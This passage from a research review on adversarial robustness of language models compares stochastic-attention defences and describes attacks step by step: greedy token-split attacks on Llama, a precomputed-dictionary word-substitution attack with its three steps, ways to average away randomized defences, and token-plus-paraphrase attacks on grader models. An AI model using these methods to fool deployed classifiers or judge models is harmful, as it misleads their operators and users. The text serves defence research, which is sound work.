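| Dynamic attention | BERT-large (336M), GPT-2, T5 | Sentiment, toxicity, spam, translation, summarization | Word substitution, misspelling, prepared texts, backdoors | Yes, with two filters but no averaging |
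| S-Attend | BERT-base (110M) | Reasoning, dialogue, sentiment | Word substitution (probably prepared texts), blocked attention | No |
| AdvFooler | BERT-base (110M), RoBERTa-base | News topics, film reviews | Word substitution, misspelling, hard-label | Only in an appendix |
| RSMI | BERT-base (110M) | News topics, film reviews | Word substitution | Yes, by averaging outputs |
| SAFER, RanMASK | BERT-base (110M) | News topics, film reviews | Word substitution | Certificates cover any attacker within set limits |
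| Random token splits | Llama (1B and 8B), smaller models | Questions about letters in words | Changed token splits | No randomness to average away |

Researchers have not run most of the tests that would show how well stochastic attention works. Nobody appears to have attacked BAM or BABN by averaging repeated answers, by preparing texts on another model, or by using only labels or gradients.

None of these tests covers jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to produce forbidden content, or prompt injections, which hide instructions in text that a model reads. Word-substitution results are a poor guide to either. Someone writing a jailbreak can reword the whole request or add pages of text, and doesn't need to find the most important word in a review. Some newer jailbreak defences do modify attention. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) rescales the outputs of selected attention heads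 (20% by default) by a factor that depends on each head's query.

Researchers are still studying random attention for images. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) combine it with convolutions that limit how fast the output can change, and report better robustness on several image datasets.

### Training on random token splits

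A tokenizer normally splits the same text the same way every time. If its vocabulary contains "revolution", the word becomes one token. But it could also be split into "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", or into ten single letters. Each split gives the model different vectors, even though the text looks the same to a person.

An attacker can exploit the way text is split into tokens without changing any characters. The attack starts from the usual split and tries every split within a small number of edits. It keeps the one that most raises the probability of the best wrong answer relative to the right one, then repeats the process. This is a greedy query attack, like TextFooler. The attacker must submit tokens directly, which is easy with downloadable weights but not with a service that accepts only plain text.

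Steger and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 1B on questions such as which of four words contains the most b's. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model got 94.0% right when the text was split into tokens in the usual way, about 64% with random splits and 6.1% under attack. They then fine-tuned it on randomly split questions using Uniform-K, which makes every possible split with a given number of extra tokens equally likely. This raised accuracy under attack to 69.6% and left accuracy on the usual splits almost unchanged.

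Results on these tasks probably overstate how well the method works. In its most random setting, Uniform-K made the model 2.8 points more accurate on random splits than on the usual ones. The questions ask about letters, which small tokens expose, but this wouldn't help with a film review.

The researchers also trained a 50-million-parameter model from scratch, which allows a comparison of randomness at different stages of training. These are its accuracies in percent on CUTE, a set of spelling and letter-editing tasks:

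| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Usual splits | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 62 | 7 |
| Random splits | Ordinary | 79 | 21 |
| Ordinary | Random splits | 74 | 43 |
| Random splits | Random splits | 86 | 71 |

Adding randomness during fine-tuning helped more than adding it during pre-training, and doing both worked best. This is encouraging for BAM and BABN, which add randomness only during fine-tuning.

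However, all this evidence concerns random training rather than random attention. The finished Llama model uses the usual splits and deterministic attention, so it gives the same answer every time. The method therefore adds no computation at inference, and an attacker gains nothing by averaging. The model's protection must come from its parameters. The result gives general support to the "better training" explanation for BABN's gains, but it does not help determine whether sampled weights confuse an attacker.

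The training noise also matches the attack very closely, because both change the token splits. An ablation suggests that the gains come from this match. In the appendix, making all splits equally likely made no significant difference when the set of possible splits stayed the same, although the main text credits the gains partly to it. Including more kinds of splits helped once the attacker searched more widely or started from a random split. BABN's training noise changes how much weight each word gets but does not replace words with synonyms, so there is less reason to expect it to cover the changes made by a word-substitution attack.

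Random splitting preserves accuracy when used in fine-tuning but not in pre-training. Pre-training the small model with random splits raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts each token) on ordinary text from 29.8 to 53.1. Its accuracy on grade-school science questions fell from 37.8% to 33.0%.

A proof in the same paper bounds how far a one-layer transformer's output can move when $k$ tokens change. The bound grows as $\sqrt{k}$ and assumes that each change replaces one token with another in the same position. The attack in the experiments splits tokens, which shifts every later token, so the bound does not strictly apply to it.

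### Does size help?

BERT-sized models do no better against word substitutions in recent tests than in older ones. In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025), TextFooler fooled BERT on 99.0% of film reviews, and BERT-Attack fooled it on 99.6%. Hou and colleagues had earlier reported that TextFooler succeeded 77.9% of the time against undefended ALBERT on news topics. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, still describe transformers as highly sensitive to synonym swaps.

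These figures don't transfer directly to current models, which are thousands of times larger. The available figures for larger models come from related attacks. The token-splitting attack gives the widest range of sizes:

| Model | How it learned the task | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-LLM, 50M | Fine-tuning (CUTE) | 62 | 7 | 89 |
| Llama, 1B | Fine-tuning (letter questions) | 94.0 | 6.1 | 94 |
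| Llama, 8B | Five examples in the prompt (letter questions) | 83.8 | 18.8 | 78 |

A 160-fold increase in size did not stop the attack. The 8B model did best, but it was the only one without fine-tuning. Earlier research cited by Steger and colleagues argues that fine-tuning on small, clean datasets makes models more vulnerable to unusual splits. The 8B model's advantage may therefore have little to do with size.

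The 8B model lost much less accuracy from random changes than from chosen ones. Random splits reduced its accuracy on the letter questions from 83.9% to 70.3%, and on questions about everyday physical tasks only from 81.4% to 79.5%. A large model can therefore look robust in a test with random typos or rewording and still fail against an attacker who searches for damaging changes.

Randomly splitting the five solved examples in the prompt also raised the 8B model's accuracy under attack from 18.8% to as much as 51.0%, without changing any parameters.

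In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) tested an attack closer to word substitution on models that grade other models' answers. The attack combines small token changes with paraphrasing, and its success rate reached 73.8% against Gemma-3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters. Open models were more vulnerable than proprietary ones, but the two groups differ in training and safeguards as well as size.

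A committee of seven different models cut that 73.8% to 19.3%. This fits the earlier result that the benefit of choosing between classifiers at random depends on their having different weaknesses. Separate models probably differ more than repeated draws from one model with sampled attention, though running seven models takes a lot of compute.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* that models trained on vast amounts of text may already have seen the test data. This could distort results for large models on the old datasets, since a model that has memorized a review's label might resist synonym substitutions for that reason alone.

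On this evidence, model size is not a reliable defence against an attacker who searches for inputs that fool the model. Testing whether size helps against synonym substitution in particular would require running the same attack on several sizes of one model family, all fine-tuned in the same way.

### An attack with a dictionary made in advance

Enhos and colleagues also designed an attack that does most of its searching before it queries the target model. The attack works only on texts labelled positive or negative.

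They built the dictionary from the 200 most frequent words in a set of film reviews, leaving out stop words and names. For each word, they ran a modified TextFooler on 100 reviews that contained it and recorded which substitutions flipped the label. A substitution scored higher the more it lowered the model's confidence, the more strongly a simple approximation of the model linked it to the change, and the more often it had worked before. It scored lower if it changed the meaning. One effective entry replaces "brilliant" with "brainy" in positive reviews. Negative reviews need a separate dictionary because the reverse substitution usually doesn't work.

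The attack itself is short:

1. Query the original text to get its label, and choose the matching dictionary.
2. Apply the highest-scoring substitutions one after another until the label flips, up to a limit of 30.
3. Undo each substitution in turn, and restore the original word if the label stays wrong without the change.

These are results for BERT on film reviews:

| Attack | Success (%) | Average queries |
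|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 97.4 | 1,439 |
| BERT-Attack | 99.6 | 787 |
| TextFooler | 99.0 | 107 |
| Dictionary from the target model | 98.5 | 29.1 |
| The same, after 2,000 practice attacks | 99.7 | 27.5 |
| Dictionary from a similar model | 97.7 | 31.2 |
| The same, after 2,000 practice attacks | 99.3 | 30.0 |

The query counts exclude preparation. Scoring about 250,000 word pairs takes less than an hour on one A100 AI processor. The 2,000 practice attacks, at about 30 queries each, add about 60,000 queries to the target and raise the success rate by 1 or 2 points. For an attacker with limited queries, the most realistic version uses a dictionary from a similar model and no practice attacks.

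This attack matters for AdvFooler, and for sampled attention if that defence works in the same way, because the attack doesn't use an importance score that noise could scramble. The dictionary fixes the order of the substitutions in advance, and the substitutions should still work as long as the noise doesn't change the model's average answer.

Noise could still interfere with steps 2 and 3. A chance wrong answer might end step 2 too early or lead step 3 to undo a substitution that the attack needs. Either error would leave a text that often fails on a fresh draw of the noise. The attacker could respond by skipping step 3 and adding a few extra substitutions, which would make the text look stranger. The attacker could also average over repeated queries. Repeating each of 30 queries ten times takes 300 queries, still far fewer than BERT-Attack uses without repeats.

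A dictionary attack also differs from the transfer attacks that Shen and colleagues tested, in which the attacker could not adjust a text after submitting it to the target. In a dictionary attack, only the list of substitutions comes from elsewhere, and the attacker keeps adding them to the text until the target gives a wrong answer. BABN's training could still change the parameters in ways that make the listed substitutions less effective, so it might help even if BABN's sampling doesn't.

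Enhos and colleagues did not run the attack against a randomized defence, so this reasoning is untested. Their BERT model was also an easy target, because they fine-tuned it on only 1,000 reviews. But the altered texts seem valid. On average, five English teachers gave 95.6 out of 100 altered texts their original label, although they often called the wording clunky or unnatural.

### Obstacles in large generative models

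Fast attention code works through the keys and values in small blocks, without storing the attention weights. A text of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion pairs of tokens, so the weights for a single head would take up 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. For each token, the code keeps a running total of the unnormalized weights and a running weighted sum of the values, then divides the weighted sum by the total at the end.

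BAM could probably work this way. The code would multiply each unnormalized weight by its noise as it processes each block, so both running totals would include the noise. Training would be harder because the code would have to recreate the same random numbers when it computes gradients and add up the penalty for every pair of tokens. BABN has a more basic conflict with fast attention, because its upward path starts from the first layer's complete matrix of weights, which fast attention avoids storing.

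Some fast methods already sample attention. *Stochastic Sparse Attention for Memory-Bound Inference* (2026) describes one for models such as Llama 8B. It divides a fixed number of samples among blocks in proportion to each block's total weight, and reads only the sampled values. *MagicPIG* (2024) also uses sampling to estimate the attention output from a small part of the stored text. So sampling is possible at this scale. But these methods are designed to stay as close as possible to deterministic attention, whereas a defence that relies on confusing an attacker's queries needs enough noise to disrupt the search.

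Sampled attention is more complicated to use for generation than for classification. A generative model writes from left to right, and each token can attend only to earlier ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the keys and values of past tokens therefore never change, so the model can store and reuse them instead of recomputing them for each new token. With sampled attention, the stored keys and values above the first layer would depend on earlier random draws. Drawing again for the whole prompt at every new token would lose most of the time saved. Many services also reuse stored prompts between requests, which would give an attacker the same draw repeatedly.

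Small disturbances can also build up over a long answer because a generative model, unlike a classifier, reads its own earlier output. If noise changes one token in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being the same as it would be without noise. Many changes would be harmless in an essay, but one wrong digit can ruin a calculation. There is little evidence on how serious this problem would be. *TokUR* (2025) notes that researchers have tested Bayesian language models mainly on simple choice questions, and that uncertainty in long answers remains largely unexplored.

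Drawing the noise once per answer can limit the problem. *Many Minds from One Model* (2025) does this by adding a random offset after the normalization layers, which rescale each token's vector. The model then behaves consistently within an answer but differently between answers, and it still runs on standard software such as vLLM. As a defence, this would resemble AdvFooler more than stochastic attention.

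Random attention also makes results harder to reproduce, both for developers rerunning a prompt to find a fault and for researchers checking each other's measurements. Some researchers already give up speed for consistency, as in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025), whose evaluations use slower, more precise arithmetic. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) shows that storing the random values used to choose output tokens makes it possible to replay those choices. Sampled attention needs far more random values, about 51 billion for a text of 10,000 tokens in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads. A service could instead store the seed, the short number from which a program generates all its random values. It would need a new, secret seed for every request, because a fixed seed would make the model deterministic again.

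The last obstacle is the computation needed for retraining. BABN made each fine-tuning step on ALBERT take 58% longer, and nobody knows how that figure changes with model size. Developers often avoid full fine-tuning of large models by training adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters. Steger and colleagues trained adapters for Llama in 1,500 steps. A similar approach might work for BAM, which adds no parameters, but its developers trained the whole model.

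Recent work on uncertainty often adds randomness where it is simpler or takes less computation than in the attention weights. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) randomly switch off parts of an adapter. *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) uses random units in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and keeps attention deterministic.

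Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, avoid retraining. They run a BERT-type classifier several times with dropout on, measure how much each token's vector varies, and use this to adjust the attention scores. They aim to improve the calibration of the classifier's confidence, and leave generative models to future work. The computation needed for each answer grows in proportion to the number of runs, typically 3 to 10, and averaging those runs would give a defender less unpredictability.
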